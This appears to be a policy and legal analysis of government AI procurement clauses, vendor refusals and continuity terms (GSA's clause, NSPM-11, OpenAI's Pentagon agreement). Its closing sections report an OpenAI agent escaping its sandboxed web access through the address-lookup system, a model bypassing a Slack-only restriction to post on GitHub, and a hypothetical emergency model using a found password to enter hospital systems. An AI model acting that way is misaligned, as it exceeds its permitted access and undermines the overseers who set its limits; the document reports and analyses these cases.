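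Companies have occasionally refused government requests that they thought were unlawful. According to a 2006 report in USA Today, the telephone company Qwest refused to give its customers' call records to the National Security Agency after the September 11 attacks, because its lawyers thought the agency needed a court's approval. The refusal protected Qwest's customers for a time, but the programme went ahead with records from other companies.

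One objection to letting vendors refuse is that they are unelected and can refuse a lawful order as easily as an unlawful one. Supporters of vendors' limits can answer that a wrongful refusal is easier to correct than wrongful compliance. A government that loses one supplier for a lawful purpose can usually find another, whereas people it has wrongly imprisoned cannot get those years back. This argument is persuasive when there is time to find another supplier, but it fails during an attack or a flood, when a wrongful refusal may cause deaths, which are also irreversible.

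This kind of check is also unreliable, because it depends on the opinions of whoever runs the company. One executive might refuse to help a government with surveillance, and a successor might refuse to help the next government enforce its tax laws. And if several companies sell similar models, an agency needs only one of them to agree.

### What did Microsoft withdraw from the Israeli military?

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of enormous numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The calls came from Gaza and the West Bank, and some of the data was in the Netherlands. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said that a review had found no evidence of the military using its products to harm people in Gaza. After the report, Microsoft began another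 review with help from an outside law firm.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence for parts of the report, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. The reviewers had looked at Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's data. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith said that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, which its standard terms prohibit. Its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

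This case gives supporters of vendors' limits some encouragement. Microsoft enforced an existing rule, investigated first, and cut off the services connected with the suspected breach without cutting off the whole ministry. The case also showed that a vendor can sometimes find a violation without reading its customer's files.

Opponents of vendor control can point out that Microsoft cut off part of a foreign military during a war based on its own investigation, with no court involved. Its first review had missed the problem, and it acted only after journalists had published the story. The cut-off may also have had little effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. An unnamed Israeli security official said the cut-off had not damaged the unit's operational capabilities.

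If that official was right, the withdrawal was less dangerous and less useful than it first appeared. Seven weeks passed between the article and the cut-off, which gave the unit ample time to move. An overnight cut-off would be harder to evade, but also far more likely to endanger people who had nothing to do with the abuse.

### Freedom to contract and to speak

The simplest argument for vendors is that a company may decide what to sell and on what terms. If Anthropic does not want to sell a model for autonomous weapons, the Department can buy another vendor's model, and Anthropic can tell the public why it refused.

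Groups from across politics have made this argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in the California case with the libertarian Cato Institute, the free-speech group FIRE, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. In Washington, four technology trade associations argued that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech and had skipped steps that Congress requires, according to MLex's *Trade associations support Anthropic's challenge to US risk designation* (2026). TechNet, one of the four, adds that the designation affects the government's ability to obtain products. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued, in a brief described by the law firm BCLP, that excluding Anthropic threatens the free market and denies the company the scale it needs to compete with foreign rivals.

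Freedom of speech protects a vendor that criticises the government, which is why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, but it does not require the government to accept the vendor's terms. The government, as the buyer, also has freedom to contract, and no company has a right to grow large on government contracts.

Freedom to contract is also a much weaker argument once the vendor has signed. A company that promises to permit every lawful use for two years has freely given up its right to refuse such uses during that time, and the agency has planned around that promise. A company that wants to be able to leave early should negotiate for that right before signing.

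### A limit in the contract, or withdrawal in mid-operation?

An agency that knows a vendor's limits before signing can buy something else, hire more staff or leave the task to people. A vendor that withdraws during an operation takes those options away, or at least makes them much more expensive. The arguments for letting vendors refuse or withdraw differ in how far they support each power.

| Argument | A limit agreed before signature | Withdrawal during an operation |
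|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Supports it, especially if the vendor explains the weakness | Supports it only for a serious new fault, when carrying on would do more harm than stopping |
| Gaps in the law | Supports it | Supports it only if the agency breaks an agreed limit |
| Interpretation | Supports it, if the contract describes the prohibited activity in plain words | Gives weak support, because the vendor seldom knows the facts |
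| Check on abuse | Gives some support, but the worst orders may come later | Supports it for a grave and clear abuse |
| Freedom to contract and speak | Supports it fully | Gives no support unless the contract includes the right |

Suppose an emergency office receives 1,000 urgent messages on the night of a flood. With the model, its staff overlook 50 of them because the model ranks some messages too low. Without it, they can't read fast enough and overlook 400. If the vendor discovers the fault that night and switches the model off, staff will overlook 350 more messages. If the vendor had disclosed the fault before the sale, the office might have bought another product and overlooked only 20. A fault that is a good reason not to sell a model for a task can therefore be a bad reason to withdraw it during an emergency. The vendor should instead leave the model on that night and tell the office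 which kinds of message to check by hand.

An abuse of power is different because the harm comes from the agency succeeding. If officials are using a model to draw up lists of peaceful protesters for arrest, stopping the work protects people, and advance notice would give the officials time to finish. The argument for withdrawal is therefore strong even in the middle of an operation. But the vendor needs good evidence, which it may not have if it can't see the prompts. Where technically possible, it should also stop only the abusive use. For example, it shouldn't cut off an account used to sort flood messages because another office in the same department broke the rules.

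## What do government access clauses require?

An agency that wants a dependable model and a vendor that wants to keep limits on it both need contract terms to that effect. An access clause is any contract term that secures a government's use of an AI system against the vendor's refusal, change or withdrawal. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the civilian agencies, drafted an unusually broad one in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It released the draft on 6 March, a week after the President ordered those agencies to stop using Claude. The President's memorandum on AI for national security, NSPM-11, followed on 5 June. Together, the two documents contain six kinds of access clause.

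| Kind of clause | Example of the wording | What the agency gains |
|---|---|---|
| Any-lawful-use term | A licence "for any lawful Government purpose" (GSA, March) | Permission for lawful uses that the vendor's usage policy prohibits |
| Non-refusal term | The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of discretionary policies (GSA, March) | An answer where the vendor's own policy would block one |
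| Continuity term | No company may be able to "disable or degrade" the system (NSPM-11) | Protection against a shutdown or a damaging change |
| Notice of changes | Seven days to report a change that "decreases safety guardrails" (GSA, March) | A chance to test the altered system |
| Precedence term | "this clause controls" (GSA, March) | Priority over the vendor's standard terms |
| Exit or portability term | Export of data in "open, machine-readable formats" (GSA, March) | A way to move its records to another system |

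Suppose a county health department asks its model how a leaking pesticide affects the nerves, but the vendor's usage policy bans questions about nerve poisons. The department first needs an any-lawful-use term that permits the question. A classifier may still block it, which a non-refusal term is meant to prevent. Neither term stops the vendor from retiring the model halfway through the clean-up, so the department also needs a continuity term, or at least enough notice to test another model.

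The department also needs a precedence term, because software usually comes with the vendor's standard terms, which may conflict with the contract. For example, the standard terms might allow the vendor to suspend an account when the contract promises uninterrupted service. The precedence term states which wording applies. An exit term lets the department take its records to another system, so it helps only once the department has decided to leave.

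### The Pentagon's order of January 2026

Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 focused on permitted uses. In it, he directed the Under Secretary in charge of acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wanted the Department to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

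This was an order to officials and did not change any existing contract, so the Department still needed each vendor to agree to the new language. Anthropic refused, while the suppliers the Department announced in May accepted.

A vendor that accepts such a term can still retire the model on its usual timetable, leave a classifier running, or decline to renew when the contract ends. The Department would need a separate promise about each. In his memorandum, Hegseth addressed a related problem, the ageing of models, by asking for arrangements that would let the Department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. That keeps the Department up to date but leaves little time to find out how a new version differs from the old one.

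### GSA's clause in three versions

GSA's March draft would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence for the duration of the contract, so a vendor couldn't have cancelled it early but wouldn't have had to renew it. The draft would also have prohibited refusals based on the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of any company whose system the contractor used.

GSA added that this prohibition did not require a vendor to retrain its model or alter the weights. A vendor would therefore have had to lift the bans in its usage policy, and probably loosen some classifiers. The draft is less clear about refusals trained into the model. GSA may have intended to exempt them, or to treat them as violations that the vendor did not have to fix by retraining. *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Ward & Berry, objects that the draft did not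 define "discretionary policies" and that safeguards from training are hard to separate from the rest of the model.

The March draft was also more negotiable than it looked, because its last paragraph allowed the parties to revise the licence, the refusal rule and the notice periods for an individual order. A vendor that an agency badly wanted might have used that paragraph to keep its usage policy.

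Contractors still objected strongly. GSA extended the comment deadline from 20 March to 3 April and removed the clause from the next update of its schedule contracts, the pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies order commercial products. On 17 June it published a new version, whose title now referred to safeguarding "data within" language models instead of safeguarding AI systems.

GSA's revised draft dropped both the any-lawful-use licence and the refusal ban, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's comparison of the drafts, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the features that the vendor sold commercially. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes that the licence was still irrevocable,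 but "strictly limited" to those purposes. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) agrees that GSA had pulled back from the sweeping licence.

Lawyers read the June version differently. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists a "no refusals" requirement among the remaining obligations. Jenner & Block's reading is more convincing because it goes through the changes paragraph by paragraph, while the Mondaq article gives no June wording to support its claim.

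GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. GSA does not appear to have restored either provision. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes what the government obtains simply as "a license to use the LLM". Neither that article nor Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) mentions a ban on refusals.

| | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | Clause in force from 19 October |
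|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | When a language model processes government data, with exceptions for incidental use | When an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Licence | Irrevocable, for any lawful government purpose | Irrevocable, limited to the contract's purposes and scope | A licence to use the model, with no reported return to the March wording |
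| Discretionary refusals | Prohibited | Prohibition removed | No reported return |
| Conflict with the vendor's terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails, subject to the law and mandatory contract clauses |
| Replacement of a model | Reasonable effort to let the agency try the successor for 30 days first (15 for minor versions) | 30 days' notice of a planned change | 30 days' notice of a planned change; 5 business days to pass on a developer's retirement notice |
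| The government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor resolves performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Other companies in the supply chain | The contractor answers for all of them | A separate set of duties for each of four roles | Duties pass to subcontractors that perform listed AI tasks and handle government data |
| Foreign models | Prohibited, including components | Contractors maximise use of models under US control | The same approach, with exceptions for open components |

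GSA's clause was first drafted as a broad claim to access, but the final version is mostly a set of rules about data. The government owns what its staff type into the model and what the model produces, and the contractor may not train models on either without express permission. A vendor can sign this clause and keep a usage policy that prohibits some lawful uses, provided the policy does not conflict with the work the agency has ordered. If an agency orders analysis of satellite images of military bases, a general ban on military work would conflict with the order, and the clause would override the ban.

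The precedence term is the strongest remaining access provision. Mondaq's comparison of the last two versions (2026) notes that the final clause supplements the standard federal terms for commercial purchases but still overrides all of the contractor's commercial agreements. These include terms that a user accepts by clicking a button, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). An employee who clicks "I agree" during an emergency therefore can't waive the terms the agency negotiated. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* criticised the similar term in the March draft for reversing GSA's decade-long effort to accommodate commercial software terms.

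When a developer retires a model, the contractor has five business days to tell the agency and must make its best efforts to provide the successor. These terms are weaker than they appear because the clause doesn't set a minimum time for the old model to stay available. Snowflake's customers got only 17 days' notice of Claude Opus 4's retirement. If a contractor had taken all five business days to pass on that news, an agency would have had about ten days left.

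Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers worse. In the June draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change. A deadline like that would have helped little in spring 2026, when Anthropic's users complained for weeks before the company found the causes.

Under the exit terms, contractors must let an agency export government data in open or standard formats and may not seriously obstruct a move to another vendor. According to Legal 500, when the contract ends they must also permanently delete the data and anything they built specially for the agency, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. This includes the weights of fine-tuned models, which have been given extra training to adapt them to a customer's work. An agency that paid for fine-tuning but forgot to send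 the written direction could lose the adapted model while moving to a new vendor.

For now the clause is a "class deviation", a policy that departs from GSA's published regulation and lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it applies to solicitations issued from 19 October and the resulting contracts, and that contracting officers may add it to older ones. GSA planned to add it to the schedule contracts in an update on 6 November.

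### What the contractors asked for

GSA adopted several of the industry's suggestions. In April, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *FINAL Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) proposed sorting uses into three tiers and applying the clause only to the third: tools that happen to contain AI, AI that helps with the work, and AI that produces the deliverables or makes decisions. In August, the coalition's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) complained that it was unclear when a language model "processed" government data. The final clause applies only where the data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, and generally excludes a contractor's internal tools.

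PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. Such a developer may have posted its weights online years ago and have no contact with the contractor who uses them. Nvidia argued that obligations should follow the data rather than the model's authorship. GSA largely accepted this principle and also let contractors stop passing on the foreign-control rules to developers of fully open models. Models with only their weights published don't qualify for that exception.

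Critics were pleased, though not completely. Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the whole rule. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, still saw several provisions that might keep companies out of the government market. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", because nobody knows exactly what the phrase means. An agency can suspend a model at any time, so its staff could lose a working tool over a test whose criteria the vendor can't predict.

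### Can a reseller bind the developer?

A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it. Agencies often buy from a reseller or an integrator, so the company that signed the contract may have no control over the model.

Suppose a firm with twelve employees sells a chatbot to a federal agency for $400,000 a year. The chatbot sends each question to a large developer's model, which the firm uses under the developer's standard online terms. If the March draft had become law, the firm would have promised the agency every lawful use and no discretionary refusals, but the developer would have made no such promise. If the developer's classifier had then blocked a question, the firm would have been in breach of its contract with the agency. Trying to get around the classifier might also have violated the developer's terms.

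The precedence term wouldn't have solved this problem. GSA drafted the term to override the developer's terms as well as the firm's, but the developer had not agreed to this and might not even have known that a federal agency was using its model. The agency could have held the small firm responsible, but the agency would have had no contract with the developer, the only company able to change the classifier.

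The firm could ask the developer to sign matching terms, known as a flowdown, but a large developer has little reason to negotiate special terms for one small customer, and the extra obligations might cost it more than the firm pays. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) warned contractors in spring that they could be liable for a model provider with "no realistic mechanism to compel their compliance". It added that holders of schedule contracts would have 60 days to accept the clause and could lose the renewal of the whole contract if they refused. A reseller might therefore accept the clause even though it knew it couldn't ensure the developer's compliance.

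The final clause reduces the firm's risk. The firm must use its best efforts to vet its subcontractors, and it can use their written assurances and existing security certificates to show compliance. If the agency terminates the contract for cause, the clause caps the firm's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25% of the order, or $100,000 here. However, Legal 500 points out that contractors are still responsible for meeting the requirements even when they don't control the model. They may also have to rely on the model's developer for information they must report.

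If access is important to an agency, it should get the developer itself to sign at least the few terms that only the developer can keep, including how long a model version will stay available and who may change the classifiers. A large integrator such as Palantir is more likely to obtain these promises than a twelve-person firm, but the agency should still ask to see them.

### What NSPM-11 demands

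NSPM-11 goes further on continuity than GSA ever did. Section 2(c) requires the national security agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to deny companies and adversaries the capability to interfere with a system. The White House addressed the memorandum to agency heads, and it does not bind vendors directly. Under its closing provisions, it also creates no rights enforceable against the government. The requirement applies to a vendor when the vendor signs a contract containing it, or when an agency installs the model so that the vendor cannot interfere.

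The word "capability" makes section 2(c) stricter than a ban on bad conduct. A vendor that runs a model on its own computers can promise never to switch it off without the government's consent, but it would still be able to do so. On a literal reading, then, no promise would satisfy section 2(c). The agency would need a technical arrangement, such as a copy of the model on a network that the vendor can't reach. Claude Gov already worked this way, but OpenAI's deployment did not. The memorandum allows for contractual clauses, so its drafters may have meant something looser and chosen the word poorly.

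The sentence is also ambiguous about approval. Under Section 2(c), no company may be able to prevent a system's use, "disable or degrade" it, or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The approval condition may apply only to modification, which it directly follows, or to the whole list. If it applies only to modification, a vendor cannot have an off switch, even one that works only with the government's approval, whereas the broader reading would allow such a switch.

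The difference would matter if a vendor discovered that hackers had tampered with a model in use. The broader reading of the condition would let the vendor shut the model down with the agency's approval, while the narrower one would let only the agency do it. The grammar slightly favours the narrower reading, as there is no comma before "without". But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports the broader one, since it describes the rule as preventing companies from disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". So do Nguyen and Horowitz's essays on the memorandum, whose central demand is that no company can do any of the three without the government's knowledge and approval. The broader reading also makes more sense in practice, because agencies sometimes want a vendor to take a faulty system down. A careful contract would set out the procedure and name the approving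 official.

Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end their contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. One refusal would hardly count as a repeated pattern, but the memorandum doesn't define the phrase or give the company a chance to reply before the agency decides.

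Terminating the contract as a penalty also harms the agency, because it loses the model that the vendor had threatened to withdraw. The memorandum deals with this by allowing waivers for needs such as urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. Each waiver may last at most a year, and the head of the agency must personally report it in writing to two of the President's senior advisers within 30 days. An agency with a waiver would do well to use that time to prepare to do without the vendor.

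Section 4(a) makes it easier for agencies to switch vendors. It gave the Secretary of War and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their procurement so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". The aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. An agency that can approve a new model in weeks also depends less on its current vendor's promises.

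Other documents should fill in the details. The memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for an update to the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, and a classified annex. Standard methods for testing models were due by 3 October. Vendors without clearances won't be able to read the annex, even if it shapes the terms that agencies later offer them. A future President can rescind the memorandum, as Trump rescinded Biden's, whereas an act of Congress would be harder to undo. If that happened, clauses already in signed contracts would remain until the contracts ended or the parties changed them.

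### How the type of contract affects enforcement

The same access clause can have different force in different contracts. US agencies mainly buy AI in three ways: as a commercial product on terms close to other customers' terms, through an ordinary government contract for something made to the agency's specification, or through an "other transaction agreement". The Department uses these agreements, which are flexible and exempt from most procurement rules, for research, prototypes and the production that follows them. Anthropic's two-year agreement of July 2025 was one of them.

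| | Commercial purchase | Ordinary contract to the agency's specification | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The vendor's licence, with the government's standard clauses on top | The government's clauses | Whatever the parties negotiate |
| Can the government change the terms alone? | No | Yes, within the general scope of the contract and with an adjustment of the price | Only if the agreement allows it |
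| Must the vendor keep working during a dispute? | Yes | Yes | Only if the agreement requires it |
| What can the agency do if the vendor stops? | Terminate for cause and claim damages | Terminate for default and claim the extra cost of buying elsewhere | Use the remedies in the agreement |

The duty to keep working during a dispute is an old continuity term not written for AI. Under a similar rule that GSA added for commercial software in 2018, a licensor may not revoke or suspend the government's rights on its own unless the contract allows it. If the licensor thinks the agency has broken the licence, it must keep performing while it pursues its claim. The "irrevocable" licence in the March draft therefore added less protection against a sudden cut-off than the reaction to it suggests, and was new mainly in the range of uses it covered.

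In an other transaction agreement, by contrast, the Department gets no such protection automatically. It has to ask for each access term it wants, and the vendor can ask for something in return. This flexibility suits a prototype that both sides may abandon, but it suits a model in daily military use much less well unless the parties renegotiate the agreement when the work changes.

Even a well-drafted clause is slow to enforce. American courts usually award money for a broken contract and seldom order a company to keep providing a complicated service. Suppose an agency pays $10 million a year for a model, the vendor breaches the contract by cutting off access, and a replacement costs $13 million. The agency may recover the extra $3 million, but perhaps only after a year or more of legal dispute, too late to help people who needed the model during an emergency such as a flood.

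GSA's clause has the same limitation. It lets the agency suspend the model, terminate the contract and recover some of the cost of removal, which helps an agency stop using a biased or insecure model. An agency whose vendor has stopped serving it needs to keep using the model, so it would have to negotiate a term that works without the vendor's cooperation, such as the right to keep running a copy it already holds.

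## What happens when an access clause meets the vendor's safety measures?

An access clause changes what a vendor has promised, but signing it does not change most of the vendor's safety measures, which are programs, training or staff routines. A vendor can therefore accept all of an agency's terms and still deliver a model that refuses requests from the agency.

The usage policy is the easiest safety measure to override because it is only a set of terms. If the vendor signs an any-lawful-use term that takes precedence over the policy, the policy's bans on lawful uses stop applying to that customer the same day. Anthropic's two limits were only written terms, so signing such a term would have removed them.

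Removing a trained refusal takes development work, and the Department seems to have understood this when it negotiated with OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract documents that the outlet sued to get. The documents defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates" and made OpenAI responsible for testing and refining them. OpenAI says it rejected this wording, and the Department says no active contract between them contains it. A government lawyer had told the outlet that the document with this wording was the signed version, but withdrew the statement hours later. The version of 27 February 2026 has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out the text, so outsiders can't check whether the wording is still there.

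Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean a model that no longer declines routine questions about pathogens or explosives. An overall refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these two meanings. A better clause would list sample requests that the model must answer and others that it must keep refusing.

Loosening a classifier is much faster, since the model stays the same. A vendor can also offer the same model at two levels of protection. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos has some safeguards lifted, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. However, a classifier that annoys an agency's analysts may also stop someone who has stolen one of their passwords, so the agency would usually do better to ask the vendor to loosen it on particular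 subjects than to switch it off.

A vendor may be unable to monitor use on a classified network even if the contract allows it. Dario Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In March, relying partly on private sources, the blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The district court's contrary finding is better supported because it rests on unrebutted evidence.

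A vendor's safety framework, which ties a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs, may require the vendor to restrict or withdraw a model. Signing a continuity term doesn't cancel that commitment, so the vendor may be unable to keep both promises.

| Safety measure | Effect of signing an access clause | What else has to happen | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The clause overrides it at once, if the clause takes precedence | Nothing, if the developer itself signs | A reseller signs, but the developer has promised nothing |
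| Trained refusal | None | The vendor retrains or replaces the model, and the agency tests the new version | The new model also answers requests that the agency wanted it to refuse |
| Classifier | None until someone changes the settings | Whoever runs it switches it off or retunes it | Intruders and dishonest staff escape the filter too |
| Monitoring | The clause may permit or forbid it | On a classified network, the vendor needs readable logs or staff with clearances | Nobody notices a fault or a breach of the contract |
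| Safety framework | None, but the vendor may now have conflicting duties | The parties write an exception into the contract, or the vendor changes its framework | The vendor has to break one of its promises during an emergency |

### What does OpenAI's agreement with the Department secure?

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, and published part of the wording the next day. The Department may use the system for "all lawful purposes" if the use is "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". In this cloud-only deployment, OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the classifiers and other protections around the model) and will not supply versions without safety training.

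It also announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The published contract wording is weaker. It bars the system from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, and the Department writes its own policy.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing. thezvi thinks this reading is arguable for the weapons directive, which the contract cites by date, but not for the surveillance wording. The date matters because NSPM-11 ordered an update of the weapons directive.

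OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. This is an obstacle for a drone that has lost its radio link. A weapon that stays connected could still take instructions from a data centre, so the contract wording still matters. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud-only condition made no difference because its model would run in the cloud anyway.

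On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI published an amendment stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It adds that the Department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from brokers. This goes further than existing law, which does not clearly restrict such purchases.

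In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) asks why the Department accepted limits so close to Anthropic's, which it had just rejected. Tillipman's answer is that OpenAI's limits refer to existing law and the Department's own policies, so the Department interprets them, whereas Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself.

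Critics mainly object that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the amendment may permit large-scale data collection. Laperruque points out that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the data covered 980,000 Americans, but the military could say it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

In a comment that thezvi quotes, Brad Carson, a former Under Secretary of the Army, read the amendment as a hostile Pentagon lawyer might, looking for loopholes. He argued that "surveillance" is a legal term for intercepting communications, so searching records an agency has already bought might not count. A single search for everyone who visited a mosque in Tulsa might not be "tracking" either, if tracking means following someone over time. Carson still considered the amendment an improvement if both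 sides acted in good faith.

OpenAI also reported that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. The amendment's published wording does not include this promise. Carson told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the promise was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work such as that for the Iran war. He is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Backlash After Pentagon AI Deal* reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, promised only that the company would not deploy to those agencies "for now". Laperruque adds that an intelligence agency might ask another military office to run its searches.

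Tillipman notes that the published wording also leaves open which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful request. OpenAI can point to the words "safety and oversight protocols" in the permission itself. The Department can reply that the protocols must be "well-established", which a week-old classifier is not, and that Hegseth's January strategy called for models without such constraints. According to thezvi, much of the fight over Anthropic's wording likewise came from the belief that an all-lawful-use clause would make it illegal to build in refusals of lawful requests.

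The February agreement has a section headed "System Oversight" that may settle the question, but the government blacked out all of it in the copy it released to The Intercept. The documents released so far on Google and xAI have no such section. In July, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Department had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails against misuse.

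Tillipman doubts the value of OpenAI's right to terminate for a breach, because the misuse will already have happened by then and termination would also remove the model from legitimate work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to rely more on bargaining power. In remarks Tillipman quotes, he said he hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

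### Do updated classifiers fit a continuity term?

OpenAI's freedom to update its classifiers may conflict with the continuity requirement in NSPM-11. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets that requirement as applying even when a company has safety concerns. The memorandum came three months after OpenAI's agreement, and it is unclear whether the parties have since added a continuity term.

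Suppose a military office sends the model 50,000 requests a day. The vendor updates its filter against malicious code, and the new filter blocks an additional 2% of requests, or 1,000 a day. The office's staff would reasonably call this a degraded service. If the update had only recorded suspicious requests for later review, the staff would have noticed nothing, and if it had corrected false alarms, the service would have improved. A continuity term that treats all these updates alike would either forbid useful ones or permit harmful ones.

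A vendor can keep updating its classifiers under a continuity term if the contract distinguishes updates by their effect. The agency could keep 5,000 past requests it knows were lawful and test each new filter on them before it takes effect. It might approve in advance any update that blocks no more than five of them, and require its consent for other updates. A vendor that discovers an attack in progress can't wait for this test, so the contract should also permit urgent updates and give the agency a quick way to reverse them. Without such provisions, OpenAI's full discretion over its safety stack is incompatible with a strict continuity term.

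### Did OpenAI's pause in September 2026 affect government customers?

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web, not live internet access. The agent found that the system for looking up internet addresses could reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. After a test question worked, it sent 18 more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

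Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes and that a human reviewer began to examine it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, partly because they were unsure whether it should be stopped.

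OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting the model search, run programs or act on other systems. OpenAI probably meant its internal work, because it listed this use beside training and evaluation and made the end of the pause depend on repairing and testing its own network controls. Read literally, however, the pause also covered customers' agents.

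The statement quoted by Business Standard does not mention or exempt government customers, so it does not show whether any agency lost a service. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, discusses federal agencies in another role, reporting that OpenAI had warned those whose websites its agents had searched in unexpected ways over the summer.

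OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A continuity term would not have helped an agency waiting for that model, because such a term protects only systems already in use.

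### What should a vendor do if a model exceeds its authority during an emergency?

A model can exceed its authority while trying to complete its task. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, a public site for software, so the model got around its restrictions and published them there.

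Suppose an earthquake has struck, and a regional emergency agency uses a model on the vendor's cloud to sort messages, update a map of blocked roads and send requests to ambulance crews. The agency receives 600 messages an hour, and its staff can handle all of them with the model but only 200 without it. The contract has a continuity term like the one in NSPM-11, under which the vendor needs approval to disable, degrade or materially modify the system.

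At 1.00 a.m. the model finds a password in a hospital's message and uses it, without authorisation, to log in to the hospital's computers and look for free beds. (Mediafax reports that OpenAI has found real agents using exposed passwords to get into online services.) If the vendor is as quick as OpenAI was in September, its monitoring raises an alert at 1.15 and a reviewer opens it at 1.18. By 1.30 the reviewer has confirmed the problem and can see that the model is logging in to about four outside systems an hour. The worst of the emergency will last until 7.00.

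If the vendor shuts the model down at 1.30, the logins stop after two. The staff then work alone for five and a half hours and fall behind by 400 messages an hour, leaving 2,200 messages unhandled by morning (5.5 × 400). They may also not know which ambulance requests the model had already sent.

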